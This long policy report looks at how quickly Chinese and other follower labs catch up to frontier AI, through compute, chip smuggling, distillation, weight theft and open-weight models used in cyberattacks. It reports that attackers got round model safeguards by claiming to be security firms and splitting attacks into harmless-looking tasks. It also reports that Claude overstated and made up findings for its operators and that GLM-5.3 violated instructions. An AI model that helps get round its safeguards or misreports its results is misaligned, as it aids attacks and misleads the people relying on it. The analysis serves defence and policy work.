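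Developers need computation for experiments as well as for the final training run, and Kaplan still calls computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Followers can skip some of these experiments but not all of them. Small developers also gain less from some improvements, which hardly work at small scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a design that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. Ho and colleagues had too little data to test for this effect of scale. The sixfold rate may therefore be a fairly good guide to Moonshot's prospects but a poor one to those of a criminal group training its own small model.

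### Buying, renting and smuggling chips

American export controls try to keep the best AI chips out of China, and China has much less computing power than the United States. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The American share of new computing power rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on Epoch AI's data. China has about 18% of the chips, so its average chip is about half as powerful as the average elsewhere. Epoch AI relies mainly on customs records, which can miss smuggled chips.

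There is good evidence of smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) considers smuggling a plausible reason for the difference. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) puts the trade at $11 billion or more in 2026 alone. The customs category includes ordinary servers, which are legal to sell, but the average price was $350,000 to $450,000, and only AI servers cost that much. If each server had eight chips and cost $400,000, $11 billion would have bought 220,000 chips, about seven times as many as the 10²⁶ run above needs. Newer chips are also faster than the H100.

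Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips in foreign data centres, which was legal until November 2026. In August, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that American officials were mapping these rentals after Moonshot released Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of having access to Nvidia's restricted GB300 chips, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

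On November 15, BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, announced a rule to stop companies from using remote access to get around the limits on shipping chips (BIS, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that advanced chips now need a licence if they go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with a Chinese parent. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need a licence, with an exception for American-owned customers. McQue's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) reports that one company under suspicion is Megaspeed, a data-centre operator in Singapore. A week after announcing the rule, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List.

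It is too early to say whether the rule works. It took effect on November 19, almost four weeks after the launch of K3.1 Pro, and the first model that a Chinese company trains entirely under the new restrictions is probably months away. Nanos and colleagues also note that a gap remains, because Chinese companies may build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimates what enforcement could achieve. The table gives its ratios of computing power installed in the United States to computing power available to Chinese companies, including what they rent.

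| US policy | 2027 | 2030, China's chip output grows slowly | 2030, it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies rent through large US cloud companies | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement on rentals, smuggling and sales | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Rhodium Group calculates that strict enforcement would double the 2027 ratio, from 6 to 12. The estimate that algorithms improve sixfold a year can be used to convert this roughly into months. If a follower has *R* times less computation than it needs, better algorithms make up the shortfall in log *R* / log 6 years, so halving its computation delays it by about 4.6 months. At the older threefold rate the delay would be 7.6 months, and at the sixtyfold rate only two. A follower could shorten the delay by giving its main training run a larger share of its chips, which would leave fewer for its customers and its other research.

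Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that tighter controls would speed up China's chip industry, led by Huawei, and reduce its dependence on American technology. Rhodium Group's figures give this argument little support before 2030. If strict enforcement made China's chip output grow quickly and lenient enforcement kept it growing slowly, the ratio in 2030 would be 5 in both cases, and strict enforcement would have given America a larger advantage in 2027. The argument could still be right about the 2030s.

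These controls have not yet had a fair test. Moonshot and Zhipu kept within months of the frontier while chips were coming through Malaysia and Chinese companies could rent them abroad. Nobody knows how far behind they would have been without those chips. In the newsletter article *AI*, Parekh (2026) expects the American lead to grow to nine months now that Washington and the leading labs have moved against smuggling, chip rental and distillation together.

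### Training one model or running many agents

National chip totals are a poor guide to whether a Chinese company can train a good model. Moonshot needs tens of thousands of chips for a few months, and China has far more than that. The shortage is probably worse for running models than for training them, as Moonshot found with K3. Bogaart and colleagues add that new chips can outperform older ones at running models by far more than their raw speed suggests. China relies on weaker chips, so its 10% share may overstate how many AI agents it could run.

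In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) puts the American advantage in computing power at 9 to 1 and expects it to matter more as AI improves. Once AI systems do much of the research, a country with more chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments. It can also run more AI workers for its economy and armed forces. On this view, a follower that matches the leader's current model could still fall further behind within a year.

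Parrack considers the serious objection that China might pool its chips while American companies kept theirs separate. If five American companies divided nine units of computing power equally, each would have 1.8, and a single Chinese national project would have 1. The leader would then have less than twice the follower's computing power instead of nine times as much.

Some attackers depend more than others on running many agents. A successful run with K3.1 Pro on AISI's cyber range cost about $42, so a criminal who wants to break into one company needs few chips, but a state that wants to search all the world's common software for flaws needs many. Chip controls can slow that search even if China already has a suitable model.

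Restrictions on computing power do very little about criminals who use Chinese models. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) argues that American chips and cloud services give these models a platform on which to spread. The November rule restricts computing power for Chinese companies, but it does not stop an American or European cloud company from running a Chinese open-weight model for someone else.

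### Training on a stronger model's answers

In distillation a student model learns to imitate a teacher. A developer that owns both can train the student on the probability that the teacher assigns to every possible next token. An outside customer usually sees only the text that the teacher produced. So a follower sends the teacher prompts *x*, collects its answers *y*, and adjusts the student to minimise

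*L* = −Σ log *q*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁),

where *q* is the probability that the student gives to each token of the teacher's answer, based on the prompt and the answer so far. The loss *L* is low when the student would probably have written the same thing.

A student can learn a lot this way, including how to plan a long task, when to use a tool and how to check a program for mistakes. It does not get the teacher's weights, and it learns little about subjects that the teacher refused to discuss or the follower never asked about.

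Anthropic has published the largest accusations. In February 2026 it attributed over 150,000 exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 13 million to MiniMax, all Chinese developers. According to The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10,000 vulnerabilities*, the three used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and Moonshot's prompts focused on agentic reasoning, coding and computer vision. In June Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of a further 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the American think tank SCSP, collects these figures and stresses that nobody has independently verified them.

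Alibaba's alleged campaign illustrates why distillation is hard to stop. The alleged traffic averages about 26 exchanges per account per day over 45 days, which looks like ordinary use by a programmer. SCSP describes "transfer stations", resellers that pass on requests and hide their origin. Some of their customers may just want to use Claude in a country where Anthropic does not sell it, so an exchange through a transfer station is not proof of distillation.

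If the average answer was 2,000 tokens, Alibaba's 28.8 million exchanges would have produced about 58 billion tokens, which would cost about $1.4 million at $25 per million tokens, a typical price for a top model. Developers train large models on more than ten trillion tokens, so the answers could not have replaced the first stage of training. They could have replaced a good part of the second stage, in which developers otherwise pay experts for examples or learn what works by trial and error. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges could have taught a model a narrow skill but are unlikely to explain its general ability.

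There is no good estimate of how many months distillation saves. SCSP's approximate figures from Epoch AI's index show the gap between the best American and Chinese models narrowing from 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then widening to 9 by November 2025. SCSP cautions that such data cannot separate copying from Chinese engineering gains. Distillation can start quickly, however. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax reportedly redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within a day.

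The sources give much less detail on the accused companies' side. SCSP reports that Alibaba denied a separate accusation about its supply of chips. Graphistry, a company that tested GLM-5.2 on security work, suggested that the model might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Zhipu did not respond to a request for comment on this, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*. The suspicion is plausible, but Zhipu would have had to work fast, because OpenAI released GPT-5.5 less than eight weeks before GLM-5.2 came out.

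By early April OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. In a memorandum the same month, the White House accused China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns". These measures did not stop the largest alleged campaign on record, Alibaba's, which began on April 22 and involved more exchanges than those of the other three companies combined. Anthropic may also have become better at detecting such campaigns, which would make Alibaba's look larger relative to the earlier ones.

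The surest defence is to withhold a model from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, but the lab then has far fewer customers for it. A lab can also block answers on particular subjects. Fable 5's classifiers send hacking requests to a weaker model, so a follower who asks for exploits collects that model's answers instead.

### Whether distillation explains Kimi K3's weak exploits

Such blocking could explain why Kimi K3 came close to the leading American models on general benchmarks but scored less than half as much on ExploitBench. Kratsios accused Moonshot of training K3 on outputs from Fable. The Decoder argues that if Moonshot learned mostly from Claude's answers about general knowledge, programming and agentic tasks, K3 would have picked up those skills without the exploit skills that Anthropic's classifiers blocked. AISI and CAISI had switched off the American models' safeguards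 for their test, so they measured abilities that Moonshot could hardly have obtained through a public account.

The explanation fits the scores, but Fable 5 could have played only a small part, because it came out about a month before K3 and was unavailable for some of that time. That was long enough to collect answers for some late training, but not to build K3 around them. Older Claude models could have supplied many more. A simpler explanation for the result is that K3 was a few months behind the frontier, and Anthropic's own models were weak at hard exploits until Mythos Preview.

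Blocked answers don't seem to hold a follower back for long. Just over three months after K3, K3.1 Pro did far better on Moonshot's own exploit test, despite the company's data filter. If Anthropic's classifiers did cause K3's weakness, they seem to have delayed Moonshot by only about three months.

### Stealing the weights

A follower that steals a leading lab's weights skips the research and training. It needs only suitable chips to run the model, and its lag shrinks from months to the time between the model's completion and the theft. A state could also train its own model on the stolen model's answers, with no filters or account limits, including the answers about exploits that a public service withholds.

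In 2024 the research organisation RAND published a scale of five security levels for model weights. Each level is meant to withstand a certain kind of attacker, which RAND described partly by the resources behind the attack.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hacker | One person, weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | Ten people, months, $1 million |
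| 4 | Leading state service, routine operation | A hundred people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | Leading state service, top priority | A thousand people, years, $1 billion |

RAND judged that companies could not yet reach level 5 and would need government help to do so. When Anthropic strengthened its security for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said that the measures should stop criminal groups and most other non-state attackers. It did not claim the same for states that specifically targeted the company, or for sophisticated insiders. This protection corresponds roughly to level 3. Google DeepMind's safety framework has used RAND's levels as targets for models with particular dangerous abilities, but this does not mean that the company has reached them.

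The gap that matters for the state's window is between levels 3 and 5. Moonshot alone has raised several times the cost of a $1 billion operation, so a government that badly wanted Mythos Preview in April 2026 might have considered theft cheap.

The large size of model weights gives defenders some help against theft. Leading labs do not publish the size of their models, but GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, which take up about 750 gigabytes at one byte each. A connection of one gigabit per second could carry them out of a data centre in under two hours. If the company limits unexplained outgoing traffic to a thousandth of that speed, the transfer takes about 70 days, and someone has a good chance of noticing it. Anthropic included such limits in its 2025 measures, but they do not stop an insider from carrying the weights out on a disk.

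No theft of a leading lab's best weights is publicly known, but that is only mildly reassuring, because a thief would want to keep quiet and the lab might never find out. Less closely guarded material has been leaked or stolen. In February 2023 Meta offered the first Llama model to approved researchers, and somebody posted the weights online within about a week. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres to benefit Chinese businesses.

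Secrets about how a lab trains its models can be almost as useful as the weights. If Kaplan is right that algorithms account for most recent progress, a few pages of these secrets could save a follower months of experiments. Limits on outgoing traffic will not catch so small a file, and an employee who changes jobs may remember what it says. By comparison, someone who steals weights gets the lab's best model at the time, but starts falling behind again when the lab finishes a better one, unless they still have access.

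Criminals would benefit from a state's theft only if the weights leaked a second time or the state passed them on.

### Improving a model that already exists

A developer can make a model much more capable without training a new one from scratch. Some of the clearest evidence comes from pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before post-training (lower is better). oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, lists the pretraining loss of four OpenAI models alongside their scores on an index of general ability that Anthropic uses.

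| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 were about equally good at predicting text, but o1 scored 15.5 points higher on Anthropic's index. If that index has roughly the same scale as Epoch AI's, on which the frontier gains 14 points a year, the gap is about a year of progress. GPT-4.5 had better pretraining than GPT-4o, o1 or o3, but scored well below o3, which had much more reinforcement learning. Anthropic's models made a smaller gain of the same kind over about eight months. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

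Post-training suits followers because they can apply it to a model they already have or one someone else has published. Davidson and three co-authors estimated in 2023 that most of the post-training improvements they examined raised performance by more than a fivefold increase in training computation would. Fine-tuning typically cost under 1% as much as the original training. Reinforcement learning has since come to require far more computation, because the model has to attempt huge numbers of tasks, so chip shortages now slow this route too. Moonshot still turned K3 into K3.1 Pro in three months.

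A limit on pretraining would not cover any of this. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that labs agree on common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea but warned that loss does not measure gains from reinforcement learning. A limit on loss alone could lead developers to use more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

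Better agent software can also make a model more capable without changing its weights. This software gives the model tools, keeps notes on what it has tried, divides up the work and starts again after a failure. In late 2024 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, got AI agents to solve 95% of a set of high-school-level hacking exercises, up from the 29% and 72% that earlier teams had reported. Palisade used ordinary techniques such as better prompts, more tools and several attempts per exercise. Newer models probably accounted for some of the gain, and the exercises were easy by today's standards, but the earlier scores had clearly understated what AI agents could do.

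Writing such software takes days or weeks instead of months, and it needs no training run. Moonshot cannot stop anyone from combining K3.1 Pro's published weights with later agent software. A hospital or water company that plans around AISI's December 2026 tests should expect the same weights to be more dangerous by the following summer.

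## What an available model adds to real attacks

An open-weight model does no harm until somebody attacks with it, and an attack takes several steps. To break in through a software flaw, an attacker has to find the flaw, build an exploit for it, choose a target and reach it, and act before the target's owner installs a fix. If *p*₁ to *p*₄ are the chances of getting through each step once the earlier ones have worked, the chance of breaking into one target is

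*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄,

and an attacker who tries *n* similar targets can expect *nP* successes.

A state with skilled hackers can already do all four steps, so a model mainly raises *n*, the number of targets the same staff can handle. Many criminals cannot write an exploit, so their *p*₂ is zero, and trying more targets doesn't help until a model supplies the missing skill. A lot of crime doesn't require that skill, though, because criminals can use stolen passwords, trick employees or exploit old, unpatched flaws.

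### Finding flaws and building exploits

Open models are already good at finding software flaws. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can find known flaws. Axios reports this beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Zhipu also says its models have found more than 2,400 flaws, including some in the Linux kernel. These are the company's own figures, and many flaws are of little use to an attacker because they only make a program crash.

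Finding flaws may also take less experience than it used to. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) mentions a Chinese-speaking group that used Claude to look for flaws and found several zero-days (flaws the maker does not yet know about) in a major security product. Anthropic identified two of the group's operators as undergraduates at a university in Hunan. Some undergraduates are excellent hackers, so this is only weak evidence that a beginner could do the same.

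Building an exploit used to be the harder step, and GLM-5.3 has come close to the model that Anthropic withheld here too. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?*, reports that it built 50 working exploits in 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview. A difference of six could easily be due to chance. The successes probably cluster on the easier flaws, so an attacker who fails against a hard one can't count on succeeding by the tenth attempt.

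However, GLM-5.3 does not reliably follow instructions. In *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that Irregular saw the model succeed at multistage attacks but also violate its instructions in separate tests. This is a problem for attackers too, because an agent that ignores its instructions may set off alarms or attack the wrong machine.

### Turning Firefox's fixes into attacks

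A security fix can help attackers if it becomes public before users have it. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, adds fixes to its public source code before it releases them to users. It describes them as ordinary improvements, but a skilled reader can work out the flaw from the code change. Security researchers use the term "patch gap" for the time between a fix becoming public and users getting it.

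At the end of October 2026, Epoch AI published a controlled test of whether an open model could exploit this gap. GLM-5.3 received only information that was public when each Firefox version came out (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). It also had the browser and a few simple tools (Cornelißen, 2026, *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits*). The model was first told to look for fixes that had not yet shipped, then worked without help in an offline sandbox. Its goal was to build a web page that would read a file from the computer of anyone who opened the page and send the file to the attacker. On a real computer, that file could have contained saved passwords.

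GLM-5.3 managed this against all six versions that Mozilla released between September 17 and October 26. It had up to 48 hours per attempt, and its fastest success took about 12 hours. The computation cost about $1,000 per version. In one attempt, the model started from the fix for a memory bug and used the bug to read and change memory inside the browser. Firefox's other protections blocked access to the file, so the model added further stages to the attack, diagnosing crashes and dropping approaches that failed.

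Six versions in 40 days is about one a week, so an exploit that is ready a day or two after a release would work for most of that week, and for longer against people who put off updates. At $1,000 a version, an attacker could keep up with weekly releases for about $52,000 a year, if the method kept working.

The attacks may not keep working. On the most recent versions of Firefox, every attack also needed a second, unpublished flaw. Cornelißen reports that the model rediscovered this flaw by itself in every attempt, so the six successes are not fully independent results. Epoch AI told Mozilla about the flaw, and Mozilla fixed it in Firefox 159 on October 27, which should make later attacks harder.

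The $1,000 also excludes preparation. Epoch AI spent over $100,000 on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment. It spent about as much on Chrome and got no comparable exploit. Ament and colleagues don't take this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed. The test also didn't include luring a victim to the page or getting stolen files past a company's security staff, as a real attack would.

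Browsers are one of the easier cases for defenders because they update quickly. Updates to router firmware and phone operating systems often take weeks or months, as Cornelißen points out, so an exploit for one of these systems could stay useful much longer. Keeping source code secret helps less than it once did. Anthropic has shown that Mythos can study Windows fixes using only the compiled program, although Epoch AI has not tested an open model on this task.

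### What criminals gain

No provider's safeguards, including those on Zhipu's own service, stopped the Firefox work, which the researchers presented as a security exercise. Anthropic had reported similar weaknesses in September. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got around GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, but Epoch AI's experience is consistent with these findings.

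In real attacks by small groups, open models have so far been better at looking for victims than at breaking into their systems. Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated a Chinese-speaking hacker who directed DeepSeek to run attacks through chat messages. The model looked for vulnerable systems, collected exploit tools and started attacks without human intervention. But the impact Unit 42 could confirm came from manual exploitation.

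*An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026), an article from RSOC, a security centre at UT Austin, describes the log of an agent that chose its own targets after a single human prompt. The agent got stuck on one product because of how the owners had configured it. It then noted that few copies were online and looked for more widely used software. Ordinary good configuration eventually stopped it. The two accounts are similar enough that they may describe the same campaign.

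Even an agent this limited changes who is worth attacking. A criminal working by hand has to decide whether a small clinic is worth a day's work. If an attempt with an agent costs tens of dollars, as it did on AISI's cyber range, the criminal can try hundreds of such targets and follow up wherever the agent finds insecure settings.

To profit from access, a ransomware gang still has to pressure its victim, negotiate and launder the payment, and an exploit doesn't help with those steps. An open model is therefore probably most useful to a gang that already runs a working business and lacks only technical skill. It is less useful to a beginner, who lacks the business too.

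### What states gain

The best-documented state campaign used a closed model. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that the company considers Chinese state-sponsored used Claude against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The operators told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms, and their software broke the attack into tasks that looked harmless one at a time.

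Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work by itself. It scanned networks, wrote exploits, tested stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, such as moving from scouting to attack. In one example, Claude worked on a break-in for one to four hours while its operator spent two to ten minutes on it.

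If people do only 10 to 20% of the work, the same staff could in theory cover five to ten times as many targets. The real gain was probably smaller. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful break-ins among the thirty targets. Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, reporting passwords that did not work and "discoveries" that were already public, so the operators had to check everything.

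The campaign used mostly standard open-source hacking tools, but it also needed access to Claude. Anthropic removed that access over ten days by banning the accounts as it found them. No company could have cut off a group that ran an open-weight model on its own servers.

Less than a year later, attackers appear to have used open models against a government. In August 2026 the Israeli security company Dream reported that suspected Chinese hackers had broken into Taiwanese government systems over four days in early July. *China-Linked Hackers Use AI Agents in Autonomous Attack on Taiwan* (Paganini, 2026) reports that eight AI agents mapped 21 systems and changed tactics when they hit an obstacle. According to TechRadar, the attackers compromised 85 government accounts and took over 2,500 personnel records before moving on to the nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies.

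It is unclear how much of this depended on open weights. CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* reports that the hackers used open-source models. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* traces the system to two open-source agent programs, Hermes Agent and OpenClaw. Such programs can also run closed models.

The attackers' identity is uncertain too. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the attack on August 13 but did not publicly blame a state. Dream's evidence points to a Chinese-language operator, but the company has not formally confirmed the operator's identity or country, according to SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government*. A private group could have run the same attack, since the tools were free. Open models make attribution harder because a difficult attack is now weaker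 evidence of a state's resources.

### From discovery to use in China

A state that wants to use a flaw has to learn of it before the maker fixes it. China's 2021 rule gives it a legal way to do this by requiring companies to report flaws within two days. The industry ministry's platform passes these reports to a police centre and the national computer emergency team. Fixes often take weeks, so officials can know about a flaw well before users are protected from it.

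The rule encourages but does not require independent researchers to report flaws, though the ministry can still apply pressure. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud company privately reported a severe flaw in Log4j, which much of the world's software uses, to the American foundation that maintains it. The ministry then suspended a partnership with the company for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry about the flaw.

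Eugenio Benincasa, who studies Chinese hacking at ETH Zurich, argues that Chinese law in effect channels elite security research into state intelligence. He thinks this could matter more than any technical comparison between Chinese and American AI, according to SecurityWeek's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm’s AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos*. Microsoft suggested something similar in 2022, when it linked Chinese groups' growing use of zero-day flaws to the rule's first full year. The timing fits, but it doesn't show which flaws came through the ministry.

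In a clearer case, from before the rule, a researcher at the security company 360 won the top prize at the 2018 Tianfu Cup, a Chinese hacking contest, by taking over an iPhone. Apple fixed the flaws two months later. *MIT Technology Review* reported in 2021 that, before the fix, Chinese hackers had used the exploit to spy on Uyghurs.

China was trying to automate hacking before today's language models existed. *Robot Hacking Games* (Cary, 2021) describes government-backed contests for programs that find, fix and exploit software flaws. The Chinese company 360 now says it has such a system. In June 2026 its founder, Zhou Hongyi, presented Tulongfeng, which he called "China's version of Mythos". The company claims the tool has found 3,432 flaws, of which Chinese authorities have confirmed 105, or about 3%. Reuters could not verify the figures, according to AsiaOne's *China's 360 says it has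 developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

Zhou puts Chinese models 20 to 30% behind in basic capability and does not claim to have one as good as Anthropic's. He says 360 makes up the difference with agents, databases of flaws and its staff's experience. In 李's *让Agent挖漏洞* (2026), he compares this to raising a model's mark from 80 to 90. 360 presents its tool as a way of finding flaws, but the tool also produces working attack code. Its agents write exploits and run them in a test environment to confirm that each flaw is real, according to CBINEWS's *360发布AI漏洞挖掘工具，周鸿祎称超过Anthropic Mythos* (2026).

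Benincasa had examined 360's earlier claims in April and judged that its AI did not yet appear to match the reasoning Anthropic described for Mythos. He compared it to Google's Big Sleep, which speeds up separate stages of the research. One of 360's claims looks doubtful, because the company said it had found a Windows flaw that Microsoft credits to researchers from Taiwan and South Korea. But Benincasa told Insurance Journal (2026) that even if some claims are overstated, they point to maturing capabilities.

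A steady supply of Windows and Office flaws from 360 would be valuable to China's Ministry of State Security, even if an American model such as Mythos could find more. 360 says it has reported 250,000 flaws to regulators over the years, and the Pentagon lists it for affiliation with the ministry. Nobody has publicly traced an attack to a flaw that Tulongfeng found, though intelligence services try hard to prevent such tracing.

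### China's account of the threat

Chinese officials describe American models as the danger. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. Martin reports that Chen warned of serious risks to China's critical infrastructure but did not allege that anyone had used either model against the country. Chen did not discuss China's own hacking operations, which Beijing routinely denies.

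Zhou, a member of China's top political advisory body, called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" and complained that Anthropic had left China out of Project Glasswing, its early-access programme for defenders. American organisations could therefore scan Chinese systems for flaws, while Chinese companies could not see the model. *Mutually assured disruption?* (Shen, 2026) reports that Zhou wants a Chinese equivalent of Mythos so that the two countries can deter each other as nuclear powers do.

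The complaint about exclusion has some merit. Chinese users of Windows or Firefox benefit when Glasswing's partners fix those products, but nobody in the programme is responsible for protecting software that only China uses. Anyone with access to Mythos could study that software to attack it. 360 has responded with a similar alliance that gives Chinese technology suppliers and operators of critical infrastructure priority access to its tools.

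The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weaker. A nuclear power can show its missiles without making them useless, but a government that reveals which flaws it holds gives its rival a chance to fix them. Attackers can also hide who they are, as the uncertainty about Taiwan shows. Zhou himself described these tools as useful for both protecting infrastructure and gaining an offensive advantage. OODA Loop, a security analysis site, notes that Washington and Beijing both promote their systems as defensive.

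### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Tests on simulated networks can exaggerate the threat because the networks usually have no active defenders. AISI's first range and Epoch AI's sandbox had none. Evidence from real networks is mixed. The agents in Taiwan found ways around obstacles on live government systems, but good configuration stopped the agent in the Texas account, and Anthropic confirmed break-ins at only a few of the thirty organisations in the 2025 campaign. Simulated tests probably do exaggerate the threat to well-run networks, but that is less reassuring for a water company with old equipment and no security staff on duty at night.

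Defenders use the same models. Mozilla says Mythos helped it find over 270 flaws in Firefox, and Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can help defenders. Zhipu lets open-source maintainers use one of its models to scan their code for bugs. Software makers can also check their code before release, while attackers usually have to wait until the program is out. Over several years, this could leave far fewer flaws for attackers to find.

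In the short run, though, finding more flaws means publishing more fixes, and attackers can use GLM-5.3 to analyze those fixes. Ament and colleagues advise developers to keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, and to stagger the fixes for flaws that an attacker could combine. Firefox and Chrome now update every week, but the model needed less than two days. The researchers do not say whether attackers or defenders gain more overall. That probably differs by product, with browser makers in a much better position than the owners of routers that don't get updated.

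The lack of known disasters is the best evidence on the other side. Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter *Interconnects*, pointed out on October 6 that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after Zhipu published the weights. According to Blanco, Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. Martin wrote in September that reports of new flaws had reached record levels since June, but attacks had not risen in proportion.

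Lambert's point counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but a month is a short time. The attack on Taiwan took over a month to become public, and spies may stay hidden for years. Investigators can also miss a model's part in an attack they discover, because an attacker who runs open weights privately has no user account for a developer to examine. Anthropic's 2025 report came from activity on its own service, and the company said it could see only how people used Claude.

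Counting all attacks is a better test in one respect, because it doesn't require identifying the model used. But most of the attacks counted are minor and fail. Taiwan was already facing an average of about 2.6 million a day from China, according to CPO Magazine, and a tenfold rise in successful break-ins would hardly change that number.

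## What policymakers assume about catch-up time

In 2026, officials and advisers in Washington repeatedly estimated how long China would take to match the leading labs. Most estimates fell between six and twelve months, but the policies they were used to support differed widely. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, said in June that America was "only six to nine months ahead" and could therefore lose the race if it regulated heavily, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, put Chinese models about seven months behind. Defence Matters reports that he wanted America to use that time to secure banks, hospitals and power grids, and to extend its lead by blocking all sales of AI chips to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thought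 a safety protocol with China was possible only because America held the lead, according to Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* (2026).

### The estimates and who made them

The heads of the leading labs mostly gave their estimates of the gap in passing. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, gave one in January 2026, according to eWeek's *Anthropic CEO*. In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he "would guess" that other labs were one to three months behind his own and that Chinese models were "maybe six to 12 months behind". Fortune (2026) reports that he treated this as roughly the time left to fix tens of thousands of software flaws. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published nine days after he spoke, argues that America and its allies might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stopped chip smuggling, closed off foreign data centres and disrupted distillation.

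Jie Tang, Zhipu's founder, made his prediction in a reply to Elon Musk on X. Musk had written that China would have a model in the class of Anthropic's Fable 5 "Probably Q1", meaning early 2027. Tang answered that it "won't take that long", according to Tom's Hardware (2026). ChinaTalk reported this as a prediction of a model on par with Mythos before the end of 2026. The date is a fair reading of Tang's reply, but the comparison to Mythos is not, because Fable 5 passes hacking requests to a weaker model. A Chinese company could therefore match what Fable 5's users get without matching Mythos at hacking.

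Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, gave Congress a figure for catch-up time in his testimony, *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*. Representative Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, gave a much shorter one in response to the *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (NSA, 2026), a warning from the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Politico's *'It's a hurricane warning'* (Nickel and Miller, 2026) gave America "at most six to 12 months", the range that probably reached the most people in Washington.

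| Who | When | Estimate | Capability | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sacks | June 2025 | 3–6 months | General | China has it | None given |
| Hassabis | January 2026 | About 6 months | General | China has it | None given |
| Mahmood | April 2026 | About 7 months | General | China has it | Epoch AI's index |
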